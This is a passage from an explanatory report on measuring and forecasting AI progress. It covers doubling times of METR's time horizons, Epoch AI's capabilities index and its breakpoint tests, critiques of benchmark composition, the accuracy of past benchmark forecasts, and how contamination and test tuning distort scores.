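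Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months, between these two rates. The UK AI Security Institute gave 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). The AI Futures Project gave 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and Anthropic gave roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (2026). METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, explains only a little of the difference from 89 days. Even a 20% cut to the last value removes only about a third of one of the nearly eight doublings since the start of 2024.

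The choice of models matters more, as the table shows using METR's corrected horizons. The table uses only the first and last model of each period, whereas METR fits a line through all the models that set a record.

| First model | Last model | Rise in horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | o1 (December 2024) | 4 min to 40 min | 6.4 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 min to 12 h | 4.6 months |
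| o1 (December 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 40 min to 6 h | 3.7 months |
| o1 (December 2024) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 min to 12 h | 3.3 months |

Horizons hardly rose in the year after GPT-4, so a trend line that starts in 2024 leaves out most of that plateau and is steeper. METR's own estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days. The last model also has a large effect on the slope, because the newest horizons are the least certain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that uncertainty alone would allow a doubling time since o1 of anywhere from 2.1 to 4.7 months.

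### Finding a bend in a line

To test whether the ECI had changed pace, Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors.

Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, because they can bend to follow chance variation. Epoch AI therefore used two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. One favoured the bend by 13.5 to 1 and the other, which is stricter, by 5.7 to 1. These odds probably overstate the evidence for the bend, because picking the best of 5,000 dates gives the lines more chances to fit noise than one ordinary parameter would. Epoch AI also resampled its data many times to see how much its estimates varied. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up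 and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

A bend is only one way for progress to accelerate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to some point and measured how well it predicted the next six months. They tested the curves on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of maths benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

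On every measure except WeirdML, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the ECI trend rises by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. The reasoning trend line was already almost 5 points higher when o1-mini came out in September 2024. Forecasters need to separate this jump from the steeper slope, because the jump happened once and the slope may continue. A fit made of two connected lines cannot include a jump, so it can only approximate one by changing slope early. That may be why the breakpoint falls five months before the first reasoning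 models.

### How soon would anyone notice?

Ho and colleagues simulated future accelerations to see how quickly their method would detect them. In the simulations, benchmarks kept getting harder at a steady rate while the models' rate of improvement suddenly rose by a factor of two, four or eight. They gave each model noisy scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, fitted the index and searched for a breakpoint. They counted an acceleration as detected when the slope after the break exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio.

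With a realistic amount of noise, they detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Surprisingly, larger accelerations were hardly any quicker to detect. Noise mattered far more, since detection took about four times as long with eight times the noise.

The method also raised many false alarms. When the simulated pace never changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Suppose progress accelerates in 10 periods out of 100, and the method catches all 10. It would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence.

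On the real scores, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just short of their twofold threshold. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7. They also note that a real acceleration may be gradual, and that a method that looks for a single breakpoint is not well suited to detecting gradual change.

### Did the ruler change?

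The simulations assume that benchmarks keep the same character while models improve. Lewis, the critic of the ECI's units, argues that benchmarks changed character in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived.

Starting in 2024, researchers released many new benchmarks, mostly for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models are best at. An index that gives these benchmarks more weight over time can rise faster even if no single skill improves faster. Suppose AI gains a steady 1 point a year in general knowledge and 3 in reasoning. An index that is three-quarters knowledge and one-quarter reasoning would rise by 1.5 points a year, then by 2.5 once new benchmarks made it three-quarters reasoning.

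If reasoning improves faster than the index as a whole, scores on reasoning tests should rise steeply with the index, and the fitting program should give those tests steep slopes, meaning high discrimination. Lewis found that the slopes of benchmarks released from 2024 on are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, or about twice as steep when he removed the penalty that pulls all slopes towards zero. This fits his explanation, but a benchmark can also have a steep slope because its questions are all about equally hard.

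Lewis thinks METR's suite also combines two kinds of task. Roughly the easiest quarter are single actions that take people a few seconds, and most of the rest require many steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete about 12% of 20-step tasks, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 36%. On single-step tasks, the same improvement adds only five percentage points. Steady progress would therefore appear to speed up once models had mastered the short tasks and begun to succeed at the long ones. Lewis finds that METR's scores rise faster from about that point. His explanation would also explain the odd result that Opus 4.6's horizon fell when METR counted its failures on short tasks as passes.

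If Lewis is right, the ECI and the time horizon both show progress speeding up in 2024 because both began to rely on reasoning tests as reasoning models arrived. Their agreement would then be much weaker evidence of a speed-up than agreement between two independent measures.

### Evidence for and against

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Lewis expects this because WeirdML is one test with low discrimination, and its mix of tasks didn't change halfway through. Epoch AI's explanation is that WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent training on working under such limits. The result fits both explanations, so it doesn't show which is right. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration would be hard to detect.

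The maths index did accelerate, and Epoch AI fitted it to individual questions rather than whole benchmarks. But Lewis points out that only one of its main benchmarks is older than 2024, and that it discriminates 30 to 40% less sharply than the others. He thinks the acceleration looks smaller in the maths index than in the ECI, as his account would predict, though he admits this may be wishful thinking.

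Scores on a single unchanged test avoid the problem of shifting weights. On the competition problems of OTIS Mock AIME, GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scored 7% and o3-mini (January 2025) scored 77%. In log-odds, scores rose by about 0.13 a month between the first two models and 0.5 a month between the last two. The first figure is rough, because a score of 1% depends on very few right answers. Still, new benchmarks can't explain the nearly fourfold difference, because all three scores come from the same test.

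The timing in METR's suite also fits Lewis's account poorly. On the original suite, GPT-3.5's horizon was under a minute and GPT-4's was over five minutes, so the best models had moved beyond the few-second tasks by March 2023. Epoch AI found that METR's series began growing about 40% faster in October 2024, 19 months later. However, the plateau after GPT-4 could have hidden an earlier change.

Nguyen and Fithian, who found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their ability scores account for this flat stretch in difficulty and still rise in step with the logarithms of METR's horizons, so the flat stretch can't explain the bend. But their statistical model assumes that every task separates strong from weak AI systems equally sharply, the assumption that Lewis questions.

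AI probably started improving faster at maths and programming in 2024. The evidence that AI progress in general sped up by 90% is much weaker, because that figure depends on how much weight the index gives to those two fields. Epoch AI makes a similar point about its own result. Software can check answers in maths and programming, so developers can easily train models to get more of them right. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

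### Release dates

Companies' release schedules can also make steady progress look uneven. The effect is worst on a chart of ranks, where ten small upgrades count ten times as much as one large upgrade. ECI values avoid this distortion because they reflect the size of each step. But a year with ten releases still adds ten points to the chart, so a fitted line follows that year more closely than a year with one release.

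To deal with this, Epoch AI drew straight lines between successive records and gave every day equal weight. Its main conclusions stayed the same.

The answer also depends on when someone checks the trend. On 2 September 2026, the highest ECI was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5 from June, almost 3 points below the trend line. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra the next day, and Epoch AI scored it at 167, nearly 2 points above the line.

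### Has progress sped up again in 2026?

The ECI shows no second acceleration. For a record-setting model released on 3 September 2026, Epoch AI's trend predicted a score of 165.3, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored 167, well inside that interval. However, the interval is wide enough that a recent change in pace could go undetected. If the pace doubled to 28 points a year, the expected score would take about five months to rise above the interval.

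METR's time horizons can't show whether progress is speeding up, because the best models have reached 16 hours, and METR considers its measurements above that length unreliable. Its task suite couldn't distinguish a horizon that doubles every two months from one that doubles every six.

Recent models are above the earlier trend on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks. But cybersecurity is a single field, and progress in it could speed up because developers put more effort into it.

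In November 2026 METR assessed whether AI research at Anthropic had sped up. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, METR estimated that the pace of progress there had about doubled. The assessment covered models that Anthropic had not released, so it may have picked up a change that public scores don't yet show. But its benchmark trend came from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, so any artefact in the original could also affect it. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

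### What would settle it

The most direct test would be to run old and new models on the same wide range of tasks, with the same harness. Epoch AI says few benchmarks cover enough generations of models for this, and it would especially like more benchmarks from outside maths and programming. If models also began to improve faster at tasks that are hard to check, a shift towards reasoning tests could not explain the speed-up.

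Researchers could also refit the existing measures. They could calculate the ECI separately from benchmarks released before 2024 and from later ones, after running enough old models on the new benchmarks and enough new models on the old benchmarks that still distinguish between them. A general acceleration should appear in both versions, but if Lewis is right, it should mostly disappear from the version based on older benchmarks. In METR's suite, they could fit separate slopes to short and long tasks, or leave out the short tasks, and see whether the bend in late 2024 remains.

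Evidence other than benchmarks would help, but it can have the same weakness. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sped up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

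Asking AI researchers how much faster they now work is less reliable still. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a report on the risks of its models, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Records of how long comparable research projects took before and after a new model became available would be better evidence, because they don't depend on the choice of benchmarks or on people's impressions of their own speed.

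## How accurate have forecasts from these measures been?

Since 2021, several groups have published numerical forecasts of AI benchmark scores whose outcomes are now known. The table compares the main forecasts with the outcomes. Cybench consists of tasks from professional cybersecurity contests. OSWorld tests simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. METR's RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, on which the starting code scores 0 and human experts score 1.

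| Made | Forecasters | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | contest entrants | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2021 | contest entrants | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | about 68% |
| 2022 | superforecasters; experts | chance of AI winning Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3%; 8.6% | it happened |
| around the start of 2025 | 421 survey respondents | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
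| | | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| | | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| | | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| | | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| February 2025 | trend line | SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 54% or 87% | 80.9% |
| | | Cybench, January 2026 | 55% or 66% | 82% |
| | | RE-Bench, January 2026 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| April 2025 | AI 2027 scenario | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 82% in late September |
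| late 2025 | expert panel | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | 14% | at least 33% |
| spring 2026 | expert panel | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 h | 3 h 6 min by May |

### The contests of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose research group had created MATH, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Entrants gave probabilities for the best score on four benchmarks, including MATH, at the end of June 2022 and in each of the three years after that. The best model at the time could solve 6.9% of MATH, and the central forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that Google published a score of 50.3%, from its Minerva model, on the day the forecasts fell due. If Google had published a day later, the same forecast would have looked much more accurate.

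The entrants had not expected a score above 50% on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly high. Their MMLU forecast missed by less, but they had considered both results very unlikely. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter, which may partly explain the low probabilities. However, Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score would be above 50% even in 2026.

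On one of the four benchmarks, however, scores rose more slowly than the entrants had forecast. That benchmark tested whether programs could recognise images altered to fool them.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate past predictions on many subjects). By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened. The superforecasters had given 9.3% for MATH, 7.2% for MMLU and 20.1% for QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. The experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% for the same tests.

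These participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Forecasters on Metaculus, an online prediction platform, also underestimated benchmark progress in a tournament with prize money, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an analysis by the funder Open Philanthropy. But it found that forecasts that were too high were badly wrong too. In those cases, the true value fell below the forecaster's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasters had judged their uncertainty well, it would have fallen between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

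### From a date to a score

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) fitted curves that predict benchmark scores from the amount of computing used to train a model. When he extrapolated to models trained with ten times as much computing, his forecasts of the average score on a set of hard tasks were off by about 6 percentage points, while his forecasts for individual tasks were off by about 18. The average is easier to predict because errors on individual tasks partly cancel out.

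Computing is an awkward basis for comparison because some developers get more ability out of the same amount. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed a way round this in 2024, which they called observational scaling laws. They took a table of many existing models' scores and used its principal components as measures of ability. The first component accounted for about 80% of the variation. Within a family of models that share a training method, they assumed that

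ability = a × log(computing) + b,

where a and b differ between families. They then assumed that one S-shaped curve relates ability to the score on a new benchmark, whichever family a model belongs to. Researchers can therefore estimate the curve from models that companies have already released, without paying to train their own. But they need several benchmark results from a new family before they can predict anything about it, so the method can't forecast models that don't exist yet.

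Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) wanted to forecast the best models of the following year, whose training nobody could know about. They therefore tried starting from the release date instead of computing:

ability = c × date + d
score = σ(e × ability + k),

where σ is the logistic curve used in the ECI. They fitted the straight line only to record-setting models. They fitted the curve to all the models, on the assumption that weak and strong models have the same relation between ability and score.

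Suppose the best models have a rating of 1,300, based on votes on LMArena, and the best rating rises by 120 points a year. Next year's best rating should then be 1,420. If models rated 1,300 solve half of a benchmark, and every 60 points adds 1 to the log-odds of solving a problem, next year's best model should solve σ(2), or 88%, of it. The predicted rating is only meaningful relative to today's models, because LMArena's ratings depend on which models are competing.

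Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways to forecast a model's benchmark score. Each started from the model's release date or training compute and predicted the score either directly or by first predicting the model's LMArena rating or the first principal component of its other benchmark scores. They tested these methods on 38 models and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. They divided the models by release order into four equal groups and predicted the scores of each group after the first from the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error for record-setting models, where 0.1 means ten percentage points.

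| Middle step | Starting from computing | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| LMArena rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Using the date to predict the principal component, and then the component to predict the score, reduced the error by about a third compared with using the date alone. But a middle step didn't always help, since predicting scores from computing through LMArena ratings was the least accurate method. There were few record-setting models to test on, so the gap between 0.082 and 0.095 could easily be due to chance. Some test periods were also as short as two months, so they are weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead.

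For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used LMArena ratings, because nearly every leading model had one. They made a low and a high forecast for each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, because scores vary with elicitation, the effort made to get a model's best performance. The low forecast assumed their own simple harness, and the high one used the best public results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one.

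The outcomes come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score was 6 points below the high forecast, and on Cybench it was 16 points above. The low forecasts are harder to judge, because we can't infer from the best public score how the same model would have done with the simple harness.

The largest miss was on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues expected AI to match the human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. AI matched them by the end of 2025, although that result covers only five of the seven problems. The team based the trend line on eight models that METR had tested without much elicitation, so they warned that the forecast might be too low. They also warned that nearly all their data came from before reasoning models.

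### Trend lines against judgement

Epoch AI's article reviews a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. The 421 respondents were unusual in that most of those with AI experience had five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

The survey's median forecasts can be compared directly with the trend line on three benchmarks. The trend line was slightly closer to the outcome on SWE-bench Verified, where the survey median was 88% and the trend line gave 87%, and on Cybench, where the figures were 62% and 66%. On RE-Bench, the survey median of 1.1 was almost exactly right, and the trend line's 0.73 was far too low.

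The respondents' written reasons help explain this. Many of those who forecast high scores on RE-Bench argued that its quick feedback suited reasoning models, an advantage that a line fitted to older models couldn't reflect. This reasoning made their forecasts more accurate, but the reasons respondents gave for departing from the trend on Cybench made theirs less accurate. Some relied on a feeling that the test was hard, and others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because these would suggest that their models were dangerous.

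In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend. However, most of the 38 questions were not about AI, and many concerned rare events or things that change slowly, which favours simple rules. Predicting no change would have been very inaccurate for Cybench, where the best score rose from 35% to 82% in a year.

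On this evidence, a forecaster should start from the trend and depart from it only for a specific reason, such as a new kind of model. But forecasters can overreact to a single new model. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the best reported score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high after it.

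The respondents also judged their uncertainty about benchmarks fairly well. They could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and 70% to 87% of these ranges did, depending on the benchmark. They did worse on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, where only 58% of the ranges contained the outcome. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

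Part of the revenue miss came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold. By contrast, respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

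### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed.

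The experts' forecast for 2026 was too low, but the result is weak evidence that models had made five years of progress in a few weeks and reached the level the experts expected in 2030. A reader commented on the article that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that can solve anywhere from about 15% to 58% of similar problems could plausibly have got this score. The best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. The forecast also counts the best result on any set, so one lucky result is enough to raise the outcome.

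In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's forecast for December and close to the other two.

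The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will go from three hours to eight in less than six months. That is more than three years earlier than the experts' median, so this is one of the clearest current tests of extrapolation against judgement.

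Individual forecasters have had similar trouble in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions made in mid-January. By early March, the author already thought the forecast for the 50% time horizon in software was clearly too low.

### AI 2027 and the dates for general AI

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and quickly build superintelligence. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked the scenario's many numerical predictions and found that progress on these measures in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. If that pace continued, developments that the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three.

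One of these measures is how much AI speeds up AI research, which is hard to observe. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project said its estimate of the speed-up in late 2025 was about the same as its earlier estimate for the start of that year. It has since lowered its estimate for the start of the year, so it thinks the grade on this measure is arguably too harsh.

The scenario's forecast for SWE-bench Verified, 85% by mid-2025, looks more accurate in percentage points than in time. *Checking in on AI-2027* calls Claude Sonnet 4.5's 82% in late September remarkably close, and it was only three points short. But the forecast was still unmet at the end of the year, when Epoch AI put the best score at 80.9%. (Epoch AI evidently didn't count the 82%, which came from a setting that ran several attempts at each problem.) When scores are this close to the ceiling, a miss of a few points can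 mean a delay of many months.

Members of the AI Futures Project also took part in the AI Digest survey. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that three of them made their least accurate forecasts on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, each time because they expected progress to be faster than it was. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that the project's expected dates for longer-term progress have since moved only slightly earlier.

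Forecast dates for general AI haven't always moved closer as scores have risen. In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus put the first general AI system about fifty years away. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median was 2033 by February 2026, but that was two years later than it had been a year before. Metaculus's own list of questions showed October 2032 in late July. Meanwhile, the best ECI scores had risen at about their usual rate.

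This may be consistent, because the Metaculus question requires robotic abilities, which are improving more slowly than the skills that most benchmarks test. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a system that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100, and in that case expected it in 2050.

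People who agree about future scores can also disagree about what those scores mean. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform human workers by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later. In the institute's 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions likewise had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Accurate forecasts of next year's scores are therefore little help in deciding whose view of 2040 to trust.

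### Which way do the errors lean?

Forecasts of benchmark scores have more often been too low than too high. The misses on MATH, Cybench, OSWorld and LiveCodeBench Pro were all too low, several by a large margin. Nearly all the forecasts that were too high were for SWE-bench Verified, so they amount to little more than one piece of evidence. The best score on that benchmark was already 72% when the survey respondents made their forecasts. Even by the end of 2025, the models Epoch AI had tested on it had together solved only 87% of its problems, so a forecast of 87% or 88% could hardly have been too low.

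Whether forecasts are too high or too low seems to depend on who makes them. The general forecasters of 2021 and 2022 were far too low, the AI enthusiasts of 2025 were roughly right, and *AI 2027* was too high. Adding a fixed amount to every forecast would be a poor correction. In 2025, it would have improved the median forecast for Cybench but worsened those for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified.

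### Forecasts further ahead

There is little evidence on how quickly errors grow as forecasts look further ahead, because few numerical forecasts of AI are old enough to check. The uncertainty in a measured trend gives a lower limit. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models improve by 0.55 of the ECI's original units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. After one year, forecasts from the two ends of that interval differ by 0.22 units, or a factor of 2.3 in time horizon by their formula. After three years they differ by 0.66 units, or a factor of 11. This calculation leaves out any error from a change in the pace of progress.

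Ho and colleagues tested how a change of pace would have affected their forecasts by using only the data available in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models. The trend line slightly underestimated the following year's scores. This is reassuring because they deliberately chose the worst starting date, but it is a single test of a one-year forecast.

Ho and colleagues' forecast for October 2028 can't be checked yet. They extended their trend line by three years, to a capability of about 4.4 units, or roughly 190 on the public index. The increase from late 2025 is three times the gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The line reaches about 164 in September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167, so the forecast is on course after almost a year. They call it naive because progress could slow if computing grows more slowly, or speed up if AI accelerates AI research.

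They also express the forecast as a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be weeks of 168 hours, because 17 such weeks are about 2,900 hours, and their formula gives about 1,900 hours for a score of 4.4 and 2,800 for 4.5. At 40 hours a week, that is a year or more of a person's work. METR's current tasks are far too short to check this version of the forecast.

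Other forecasts are hard or impossible to check because the measure was dropped or changed. Pimpale and colleagues gave March 2026 as their central date for a model scoring 90% on SWE-bench Verified, with an interval running to September 2027. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 because of faulty tests and contamination. If developers stop reporting scores, we may never learn when a model would have reached 90%. AI Digest asked survey respondents whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so the question can't be resolved. OSWorld is still in use, but its maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after the change are hard to compare.

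A benchmark can stop being informative once models master it, even if people still run it. The last forecasts in Steinhardt's contest were for June 2025 scores on MATH and MMLU, which models had mastered by 2024. Those scores could confirm that the forecasts from 2021 were too low, but couldn't show whether anyone had foreseen the later progress.

Forecasters then have to move to a new benchmark, which has no trend to extend. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) tested how well scores can be predicted from a written description of a test. GPT-5 was given descriptions of published experiments with GPT-4 and GPT-4o and asked to predict the scores. On experiments from 2025, it was off by 15 points on average, compared with 23 for always guessing the mean. Seven doctoral students who tried a small sample did only slightly better than guessing the mean.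 GPT-5 was better at predicting which of two related sets of questions would be harder, so a description gives some idea of a new test's difficulty before anyone has run it.

### Abilities with no trend to extend

All these forecasts concern tests that already existed, mostly ones on which AI had begun to succeed. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation works quite well for tasks AI has begun to do but fails for those it can't yet do at all. He expects most of AI's future economic value to come from the second kind, so he thinks forecasters who only extend trends will greatly underestimate that value.

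He gives several examples. In 2013 the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that what computers could do depended on whether a programmer could write rules for every situation. Neural networks then learned many tasks that nobody could write rules for. Later in the decade, economists described AI as cheap prediction, because the systems of the time mostly classified and predicted things. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do. It included none of the abilities that seemed most important by 2025, such as programming, mathematics and answering questions about a text.

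Erdil makes the same objection to the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from studies suggesting that language models could affect 20% of work and that automating 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work, would be worth the cost. He assumed that AI would reduce the total cost of this work by about 15%, which raises its productivity by 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives 0.8%, close to his figure. Erdil thinks this estimate is reasonable for better versions of 2024's language models, but expects AI in ten years to do many things that those models can't.

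The record partly supports Erdil. The worst miss in the table was on MATH, where the best model had scored only 6.9%. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% in spring 2026 to 62.7% by September, with the same harness. When scores are near the bottom of a test's range, forecasters have hardly any trend to extend. But Erdil picked his examples knowing how they turned out, and an argument that present abilities are a poor guide can't be used to predict which new ones will appear or when.

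To fill that gap, Erdil starts from the human brain. A brain does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 30 years is about a billion seconds, so a person uses about 10²⁴ operations to learn by the age of 30. The largest AI models are already trained with more than that. Since they still can't match people at everything, Erdil concludes that their learning algorithms are worse, and asks how much computing researchers will need to find a better one. Evolution produced the brain's algorithm with at most 10⁴⁵ operations, and he estimates that all AI computing so far has used up to 10³⁰.

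He treats every tenfold increase between those two numbers as equally likely to be enough. If total computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the fifteen tenfold steps, which gives a 20% chance. He halves this to 10% to allow for mistakes in the model, but says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

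The result depends heavily on the upper limit, which is far less certain than the slope of any trend line in the table. If researchers can search much more efficiently than evolution did and need at most 10³⁵ operations, three steps out of five give a 60% chance before he halves it. A bad forecast of a benchmark score usually becomes obvious within a year or two, but nobody can check a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 until then, and even the outcome won't show whether 10% was right.

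## When is a score higher or lower than the real ability?

Comparing forecasts with published scores assumes that the published scores are right, but they can be well above or below a model's real ability. Classical test theory treats a score as a true score plus random error, and random errors mostly cancel out on a long test. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that many errors in AI scores are not random. Rewording the questions, changing a setting or adding text before the question can push a model's results in one direction. They therefore write, in effect,

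score = true score + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error.

A longer test in the same style and with the same settings reduces only the last term.

A forecaster also needs to know whether the error changes over time. If every model scores 10 points too low, the trend line is at the wrong level but has the right slope. If that error shrinks to zero over a year, scores rise by 10 points more than ability does. And if a fifth of the questions are impossible to get right, scores will level off at 80% no matter how good the models become.

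| Source of error | Score is | Usual effect on a trend |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | too high | steeper, as newer models have seen more of the test |
| Tuning to the test | too high | steeper while developers concentrate on that test |
| Publishing only the best of many attempts | too high | higher level |
| Shortcuts | too high | steeper if stronger models find more of them |
| Faulty questions and over-strict scorers | too low | ceiling below 100% |
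| Weak elicitation | too low | lower level, then a jump when the harness improves |
| Small computing budget | too low | flatter if newer models gain more from long reasoning |

### Memorising, tuning and cheating

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's problems and has also memorised the answers to a random 10% of them. It will score 64%, because memorisation adds the 4% of problems that it knows the answers to but could not have solved. If its successor can solve 65% but has memorised 30%, it will score 75.5%. Contamination has turned a real gain of 5 points into an apparent gain of 11.5. This is a common danger with public tests, because copies of the questions and answers spread across the web and into later training data.

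Developers can also raise a score without training on the test itself. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports a suspicion that developers choose training examples that closely resemble the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark of software bugs. A model trained this way may have become better at fixing such bugs, but its score will exaggerate how good it is at other programming. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to raise it.

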